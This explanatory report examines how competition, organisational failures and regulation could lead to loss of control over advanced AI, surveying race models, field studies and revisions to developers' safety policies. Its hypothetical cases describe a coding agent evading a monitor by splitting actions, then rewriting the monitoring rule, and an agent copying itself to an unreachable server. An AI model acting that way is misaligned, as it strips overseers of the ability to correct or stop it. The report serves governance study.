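# How organisations and politics could lead to loss of control over advanced AI

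## What is loss of control, and what makes a route to it organisational or political?

Loss of control, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the worry decades ago, but it remains hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Much of the writing on the subject treats it as the engineering problem of building a system that does what its makers intend. But companies build these systems, managers decide where to use them, and governments decide what the companies may do. People could therefore lose control because of how companies and governments behave, even if the technical fault is small, known or fixable.

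### How developers make and test AI systems

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training gives a model its abilities. The developer's computers run the model through enormous numbers of examples and practice tasks, and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside it so that its outputs score better. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it.

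An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, to carry out long tasks with little human direction. An agent that goes wrong may delete a file or make an unwanted payment, while a chatbot usually just gives a bad answer.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers often run them in an isolated environment, or sandbox, which restricts the model's access to the internet and other machines to contain mistakes. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. Outsiders tend to overlook it because they see no product, yet a company may use an agent to work on its own code, including the software that monitors agents.

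### What counts as losing control

The definition in the opening sentence comes from the main text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which differs slightly in meaning. If engineers knew exactly how to recover a system, but doing so would take a year and cost tens of billions of dollars, the main text's definition would include the case, while the glossary's would exclude it because a clear path exists.

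Bengio and colleagues argue that such an event can happen only if a system has the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. These conditions concern *active* loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control even without such behaviour.

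Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought a single definition too coarse and proposed three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain, and they do not count it as loss of control. They give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, with human extinction as the main example.

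They arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works on the risks of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in today's money, a threshold taken from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

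The degrees are useful, but the numbers behind them are less reliable than the graph suggests. Its two axes are severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both, so no scenario can score high on one and low on the other. The graph therefore has no place for an AI system that stayed for years on servers nobody could clear but did little damage, which would be very persistent and not at all severe. The absence of small scenarios is also weak evidence that small events fall outside the concept, since people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe events that do little damage. Stix and colleagues do say that their boundaries are inexact, and they leave human disempowerment out of scope.

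In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead by defining control, which they say writers on the subject rarely do before describing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, whoever is in control must also be able to change those goals later, and must have a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again to check whether the intervention worked. A thermostat is the simplest example, and the same loop describes a company or a government.

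A loop must also be fast and strong enough for what it faces. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a day will not keep a room warm, nor will one attached to a heater too small for the weather. Chin and colleagues take this point from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety. They also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do given how it makes decisions. A heater that could warm the room will still fail if its settings never allow full power. Similarly, an institution may have full legal power to halt a project but a habit of never using it. The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole, as when a delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time.

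On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence, where judges lose control of the process but no AI system takes it over. They conclude that groups can lose some control to AI that is far below superhuman ability, and that one should always ask who has lost control and at what level.

An invented case shows how much these accounts differ. An AI agent copies itself to a rented server, where the company operating the agent can't reach the copy. Two days later, the server's owner notices odd traffic and switches the server off. The incident costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

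In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) judge control by whether the human operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. The operator could not do so for those two days, so by this test control was lost. Read literally, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports the same conclusion, because it refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues think that reading is too broad, since the code reserves the term for risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would also cover the case, as its definition includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope. By the main definition of Bengio and colleagues,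 the case was not a loss of control, because recovery was easy. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. Chin and colleagues would presumably say that the operator lost control of one thing but the server's owner never lost control.

The disagreement matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report. Under a broad definition, regulators would receive so many reports of minor events that they might stop reading them, but if the definition were very narrow, the first report would arrive too late for anyone to act. It is therefore sensible to reserve the term for the outcome itself, in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, and to treat deviations as possible warnings of it. This report uses "loss of control" in that sense from here on.

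### The fault and the organisation around it

A technical fault produces dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but organisations decide whether anyone looks for the fault, whether those who notice it report it, and whether anyone stops the system.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the first half of this on a harmless scale. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and no test with the coin in its usual place would have revealed that. For the same kind of fault to do serious harm, someone would have to give an agent access to something important, relying on tests that had likewise failed to reveal the fault. Bengio and colleagues note that economic incentives and strategic pressures shape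 such deployment decisions. Deployers may be tempted to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

A route to loss of control is organisational when people inside a company had the power to stop the chain of events, had the necessary information or could have got it with reasonable effort, and did not act because of their incentives, their procedures or the way authority was divided among them. It is political when those people sit in governments or legislatures, or when the reason they did not act lies in relations between states. The condition about information is needed because, in hindsight, one can nearly always find somebody who might have prevented an accident, so without it nearly every accident would count as organisational.

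One good objection to drawing the line here at all is that if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, an excellent company may miss the fault as easily as a careless one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes evaluations less reliable. Better management can't find a fault that no known method can detect, but there is still an organisational question, because someone has to decide whether to use a system that nobody can properly test. Organisations would also still matter after a technical solution. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions would occur from time to time, and people would have to contain them.

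### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers already have a way to analyse technical and organisational causes together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) for hazardous industries. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI.

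In STAMP, an approach to accident analysis, a system is safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints, and an accident happens when the arrangements for keeping it there fail. In these arrangements, a controller acts on a process through actuators, learns the results through sensors, and relies on an internal picture of the process, called its process model. If the process model is wrong, the controller may act correctly for the situation the model describes but cause harm in the real one. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as designed, whereas older methods of analysis look mainly for the part that broke.

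A controller in this scheme can be software, a shift manager, a board of directors or a ministry, so one diagram can show every level from the machine up to the regulator, with instructions going down and reports coming up. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, and then looks for actions that would be unsafe and what could cause them.

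Barrett and colleagues worked through only one simple arrangement, a single controller during normal operation. They left for later the cases with many AI agents, with systems that modify their own training, and with no single controller. Several companies racing one another under several governments have no common controller, so STAMP suits the chain from a developer's engineers to its regulator much better than it suits the contest between developers.

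### One fault, from the engineers to the regulator

Suppose a frontier developer is training a coding agent that loses points whenever a job runs late. The company's monitoring software sometimes pauses a job so that a person can check it. During training, the agent learns to split risky actions into steps too small to trigger the monitor, which nobody intended.

An engineer who reviewed the scoring rule could have spotted the problem and exempted paused jobs from the penalty in an afternoon, but nobody is assigned to review scoring rules.

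The evaluation team has nine days before launch. Its tests measure whether the agent finishes its work and refuses harmful requests, but not how it behaves around the monitor. One tester, reading logs by hand, sees the pattern in 3 runs out of 400 and files a note. Her manager grades it "low" because the runs did no damage. He could have held the agent back for a week while the team wrote a proper test. Instead, the company deploys the agent internally and lets it edit the company's shared code, which includes the monitor.

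The board meets once a quarter. Its safety paper lists only findings graded "high" or above, and because there are none, the directors approve wider use. They have the authority to delay it, and a director who had asked to see the low-graded findings might have done so. In STAMP's terms, the sensor worked, but its signal did not reach the board, which acted on a false picture of the process.

The regulator hears nothing because the law in this story only requires the company to report serious harm and to file documents before a public release, and there has been no serious harm or public release. The regulator also has no right to see records of internal use, and no inspector with enough technical knowledge to understand them. It could have found the tester's note if it had both.

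Two months later, a stricter monitoring rule obstructs the agent, and the agent rewrites the rule. By now several hundred copies are running on the company's servers, and the engineers no longer know which logs to trust. If they can recover by shutting everything down for some weeks, at a cost of billions, this is bounded loss of control. If some copies also hold passwords to outside systems, shutting down the company's own servers will not be enough. Everyone involved followed existing procedures, and stopping the agent became harder at each stage.

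Most of the proposed routes to loss of control explain why people miss chances to prevent it. Competition between developers can leave only days before a launch. Organisational failure can lead staff to grade a correct observation as minor, and weak internal checks leave the board with nobody to tell it that the grade is wrong. Weak regulation leaves inspectors without powers or expertise, and rivalry between states gives governments a reason not to provide them. Gradual delegation can happen without any of these failures. People hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back.

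## Does competition make organisations take more risk?

In a race dynamic, each competitor accepts more risk because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Precautions take time and money, so a company that takes fewer of them can move faster. If something then goes badly wrong, other people bear part of the cost. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a company that considers only its own finances has little reason to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues add that the incentive to avoid harm is even weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

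Competition can also make organisations take less risk, because a careless company will lose customers if they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger, but formal models show what conditions are needed for a race to become dangerous, and studies of other industries show whether those conditions have existed elsewhere.

### A race between two teams

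In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

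A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by setting its own safety just below s − D. That gives the follower a safe win with a probability of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

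s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader who wants to stay in front can keep its safety no higher than D/e (or 1, if D is larger than e).

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, a follower that loses gets nothing. If the leader chooses s = 0.6, the follower can win with a safety just under 0.4, and it prefers an almost 40% chance of a safe win to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the follower could catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would gain it nothing. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, a follower that loses still gets half the value of a safe outcome, so the leader can keep s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

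The follower never builds anything in this model, but without it the leader would choose complete safety, because nothing else rewards haste. This assumption is generous to monopolists, and it makes rivalry the model's only source of danger.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then give each team a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and the race is safer. When everyone knows everyone's capability, adding teams always increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With μ = 1 and e = 1, their formulas put the chance of disaster at two in three for two teams and five in six for five teams.

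More surprisingly, they found that information increases the danger. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in the same two-team race is only one in two. Teams that can't see the gap between them have less reason to cut safety to match it. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but it has the opposite effect if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

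Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the team with the highest score always wins in this model, whereas real research involves luck. In their version, the better team's chance of winning depends on the size of its advantage and on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. If the better team's score is 0.2 higher, it wins about 55% of the time at m = 1 and about 98% at m = 20.

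When teams learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut their safety drastically. The second effect is larger only in races where a tiny lead decides who wins. In other races, publishing capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. What Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information" is therefore a weak argument for secrecy in those races.

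A company may also want to know whether its rival has stopped, not only how good the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the technology of whichever firm is further ahead. Once its rival has stopped, a firm will carry on as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the added risk. For example, it will continue if another month of work would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster.

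If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the two rates meet, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they detect this too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection mostly helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop under any circumstances, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

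This fits what some of the people involved say. Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. However, the model includes only the firms' profits. Even two firms that coordinated perfectly would stop only when the risk to their own business became too large, which could be much later than the rest of the world would like.

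### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that even a great danger may not stop firms from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

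Dziuda gives the reason in an account by her school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion, that firms race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. But the argument depends on the firm believing that its withdrawal would change little. That belief is doubtful when there are only two or three serious competitors, since one firm's exit would leave the race visibly less crowded. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on it, because they show that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too.

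The number of firms also changes what a government should do about resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources can lower the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm spends part of them on safety, but raises the risk when the number is above it. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. Merging all the rivals would not remove every reason to hurry, because a monopolist can still be impatient. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies impatience as one part of the incentive to race, along with the harm that a firm imposes on others and the contest for the prize.

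### Safety gains that firms spend on speed

Research that makes expensive precautions cheaper can completely fail to reduce risk, according to a model that Robert Trager and four co-authors built in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how it works (SPT stands for "safety-performance tradeoff"). After a breakthrough in safety, a firm can keep its product as it is and enjoy the lower risk, or build something more powerful until the risk is back where it was. Drivers with seat belts usually offset only a small part of the safety benefit by driving faster, but firms that have to outdo a rival may offset all of it.

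The exception is a firm that has already pushed performance so far that going further is prohibitively expensive. It can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the risk falls. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. A small breakthrough may therefore fail to reduce the risk from moderately careful companies, though a large one still does.

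The result doesn't hold in every race. Suppose a breakthrough in the two-team race above halves how much each unit of safety slows a team down. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can then keep a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the follower gains less by reducing safety. The two models give different results because Armstrong and colleagues give the winner a fixed prize, whereas in Trager and colleagues' model a more powerful AI is worth more. The second assumption seems closer to the present AI market, where customers pay for better AI models.

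### When would regulating a race help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour earns more. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one, but if it always skips precautions, it loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is close and much larger than any profit along the way, developers who are all unsafe earn on average about v(1 − p) times as much as developers who are all safe, because they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − p. They would therefore do better if everyone were safe whenever v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p > 1 − 1/v.

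An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the entire prize instead of half. This makes unsafe behaviour more attractive to copy, so safe behaviour spreads only when the risk p is above 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, that threshold is about 0.78, but all the developers would be better off safe once the risk is above about 0.33. Regulation helps between these two levels, where developers would otherwise drift towards unsafe behaviour. Above 0.78, they choose safety anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety does harm when the risk is below 0.33, because it delays something worth having.

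That last conclusion is about welfare, which they measure as the developers' average payoff. They checked that the results hold when the racers share a setback among themselves, but they don't count the effects on people outside the race. Leaving a race alone at a 30% chance of failure may be sensible when failure means a ruined project, but it would be reckless if failure meant loss of control.

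In the model, safe behaviour does much better when the prize is far off, even without any rule, because steady profits then matter more than arriving first. A regulator deciding whether to step in should therefore ask how soon developers expect to win. A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding pledge and punishing only those who break it. In the model this works in every short race, but it requires somebody who can detect and punish broken pledges.

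### What if unsafe products cost their makers money?

Several of the results above depend on the assumption that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points this out about the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where all teams get 0 whoever is to blame. Liability would change that. Suppose the team that causes a disaster, and only that team, pays a penalty as large as the prize. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the follower would now undercut the leader only if its own chance of a safe win were above 50%. The leader could keep its safety at 0.7, where it previously had to accept 0.2. (Armstrong and colleagues don't consider penalties, but the arithmetic is the same as before.)

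Liability works only if somebody can collect the penalty. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue in. Liability is therefore much better suited to small AI accidents than to loss of control. Even for small accidents, its effect is uncertain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that supplies an AI model to other firms and becomes liable for accidents. This liability can raise or lower total investment in safety, depending on how costs behave. In one case, the supplier charges higher fees and investment stays the same.

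Customers can also penalise a company for taking risks by refusing to buy its products. If they can see how safe a product is, precautions stop being a competitive disadvantage and may even become an advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses drug makers as an example. They compete fiercely and lose money for every month a drug is delayed, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety, because regulators must approve a drug before it is sold, courts award damages, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Buyers of AI find safety much harder to judge.

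*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that competition also reduces how much each firm invests in safety research that it must pay for up front, because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover that fixed cost. But when products are close substitutes, firms may compete so hard on safety that they overspend on it. The evidence the paper reviews on liability is also mixed, and liability sometimes has little or no effect on how safe products are.

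### What happened in other industries

Economists have measured the effect of competition on safety or quality in several real markets, and their findings go in both directions.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Motorists wanted their cars to pass, and the extra pollution harmed other people. Facilities weren't free to compete on price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers. Comparing places with more and fewer rivals gives weaker evidence than an experiment, but the loss of customers is fairly direct evidence of the pressure on facilities to pass cars.

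The case most like a technology race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and the first to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a public database that scores the quality of every structure by objective measures. Proteins that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists worked out their structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the drop in quality didn't happen only because promising proteins were harder to work on. Difficulty alone should have lowered quality equally in both kinds of group.

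Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest for the smaller carriers. Rose measured profits, which can fall because of competition, a recession or bad management, so the finding is weaker evidence against competition than readers often assume. It also applies only indirectly to AI. A developer with little cash may cut corners even if it has few rivals, and a rich developer in a close race may have the money for safety but not the time.

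In US nuclear power, by contrast, more competition was followed by better safety. When states restructured their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to earn their income in the market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after their sale, with those that utilities kept. It found that safety improved after the sales and the plants produced more electricity, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so owners had a financial reason to run it steadily, which also served the public's interest in safety. Federal inspectors also continued to monitor every plant, whoever owned it. The study can't show much about the risk of a meltdown, though, because meltdowns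 are so rare.

Competition also seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. In 2006 the government introduced a reform that encouraged hospitals to compete for patients at prices it set. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had several hospitals to choose from with areas where they had few, before and after the reform. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, at no extra cost.

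Neither hospitals nor emissions testers could compete freely on price, so they competed on what their customers wanted, which was survival for patients and a certificate for motorists. This suggests that the amount of competition matters less than whether the people choosing between competitors would themselves suffer from a lapse in safety.

### Games and experiments about AI races

A few researchers have simulated AI races with human players. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Companies generally raced each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.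 Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, and even then deception was common. Good outcomes nearly always required players to coordinate against their immediate incentives.

These findings show how a race could unfold, but not how likely it is. The evidence is what three facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risk. Nobody ran a version without rivals for comparison.

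Laboratory experiments can control such things better. Earlier experiments on contests unrelated to AI found that people often take more risk when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they have little chance of winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a race around the choice between speed and safety. The 338 online participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever had gone further by the end won a prize.

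A winner could then lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who won by choosing Unsafe in every round had only a 10% chance of keeping the money. Even so, many players in that group chose Unsafe often.

The experiment confirmed neither of the predictions registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In later exploration of the data, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had also chosen Safe.

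The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both sides had last played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely so. By contrast, the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people take more risk, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone. And the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment left out the risk of harm to others, which drives most of the worry about AI. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits.

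AI models are a poor substitute for human players in the missing versions of the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models on the same game and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people and varied less. Their behaviour could still matter in its own right if companies begin to leave such decisions to them.

### When competition lowers safety

The models and field studies suggest that competition tends to lower safety when coming first is worth far more than coming second, the competitors are closely matched, precautions take time, and the people who choose the product neither see the danger nor bear it. The race in structural biology had most of these features, and the quality of the work suffered. Hospitals and nuclear plants faced different conditions. They lost patients or income when safety lapsed, and fixed prices for hospitals and inspections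 of nuclear plants ruled out some of the cheaper ways to compete.

Frontier AI has some of each. A customer whose AI agent deletes a database will notice and complain, and may move to another supplier, so competition probably makes developers better at preventing failures of that kind. But customers can't observe how well a developer guards against loss of control, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything, and no penalty afterwards could match the damage. The same competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while weakening the precautions against loss of control, and customer satisfaction would be no evidence against this.

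The size of the effect is unknown. The alarming percentages in the models come from assumed numbers, and none of the field studies involves a prize or a hazard as large as those of advanced AI. The effect also depends on whether developers believe they are in a close race that a small lead will decide, because they will cut their precautions if they believe this, even if they are wrong.

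## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments under competition?

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the developer would stop. Since 2025, several of the largest developers have loosened their rules on stopping. Comparing the documents shows this, but it is much harder to tell whether competition was the reason.

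### How a frontier safety policy works

A developer starts by choosing capabilities that would make a model dangerous and defining a threshold for each. For example, Google DeepMind sets one threshold at the point where AI has substantially accelerated AI research. The developer also promises to test its models at certain points. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of further tuning.

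If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to put particular safeguards in place, such as better protection against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous answers. If the safeguards aren't ready, it has to delay the release or pause training. The time lost to a pause hurts a company most when the race is close.

A pledge to pause could make rivals slow down too if they believe it, as in some of the race models, but every developer writes its own policy and can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the few legal limits on such changes. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed policy with a justification, and signatories to the EU's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office, but neither rule stops a company from promising less.

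### What the companies changed

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and traced individual commitments from one version to the next.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI listed this clause in its change log, but didn't list that a commitment to enable outside research and government access had become discretionary.

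OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's release would raise the overall level of risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This makes sense for misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack can choose the less protected model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, where the danger comes from the system itself, so a second poorly controlled system adds its own chance of disaster even if a rival has already released one.

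Anthropic loosened its pledge in stages. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. In October 2024 it allowed its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy to approve interim measures when the required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu considers this a weakening that Anthropic left out of its change log. But the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, so how much the pledge weakened depends on how honestly the company would judge whether they did. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stricter security than the company had.

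Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that promise. Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It separately set out what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels.

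Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its safety framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The previous threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating". DeepMind removed that figure, which will make it harder for outsiders to show that a model has reached the threshold, though its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". The next revision, in April 2026, mostly strengthened existing commitments.

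Meta's policy used to rule out releasing a model with a "high" risk rating. Since April 2026, it has allowed this if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. The earlier policy also provided for reducing the risk to moderate, so the change may be smaller in practice than it appears from the new wording. Meta added 57 commitments in the same revision.

xAI replaced its commitment to external testing of its safeguards in August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lowered its scores for outside verification as a result. In June 2026 xAI also gave up a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a standard test, in favour of a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable. Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's revisions.

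Across all the revisions that Zhu traced, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments; with those included, the 230 make up slightly less than half of all changes. It also gives the loss of a pledge to pause the same weight as Microsoft's decision to review its policy every twelve months instead of every six. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Language models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied.

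Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening their safety commitments than about strengthening them. The companies' own accounts failed to properly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. But the gap nearly disappears if mentioning the general type of change counts as disclosure, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings then undisclosed.

### Testing, safety reports and ratings

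A company can also leave its policy unchanged but rush the work the policy requires. OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had "failed" the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the *Post*'s report in arguing that competition is driving a race to the bottom. In March 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, about three weeks before it published the model's safety report.

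The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its first example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project is a watchdog that looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often companies keep them.

In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. He adds that published evaluations may not represent how the companies have actually used the models.

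This evidence shows that developers sometimes hurry or publish late, but not that testing time has shrunk as rivals have drawn closer. Showing that would require data from many releases on when testers first received the model and how long they had before launch.

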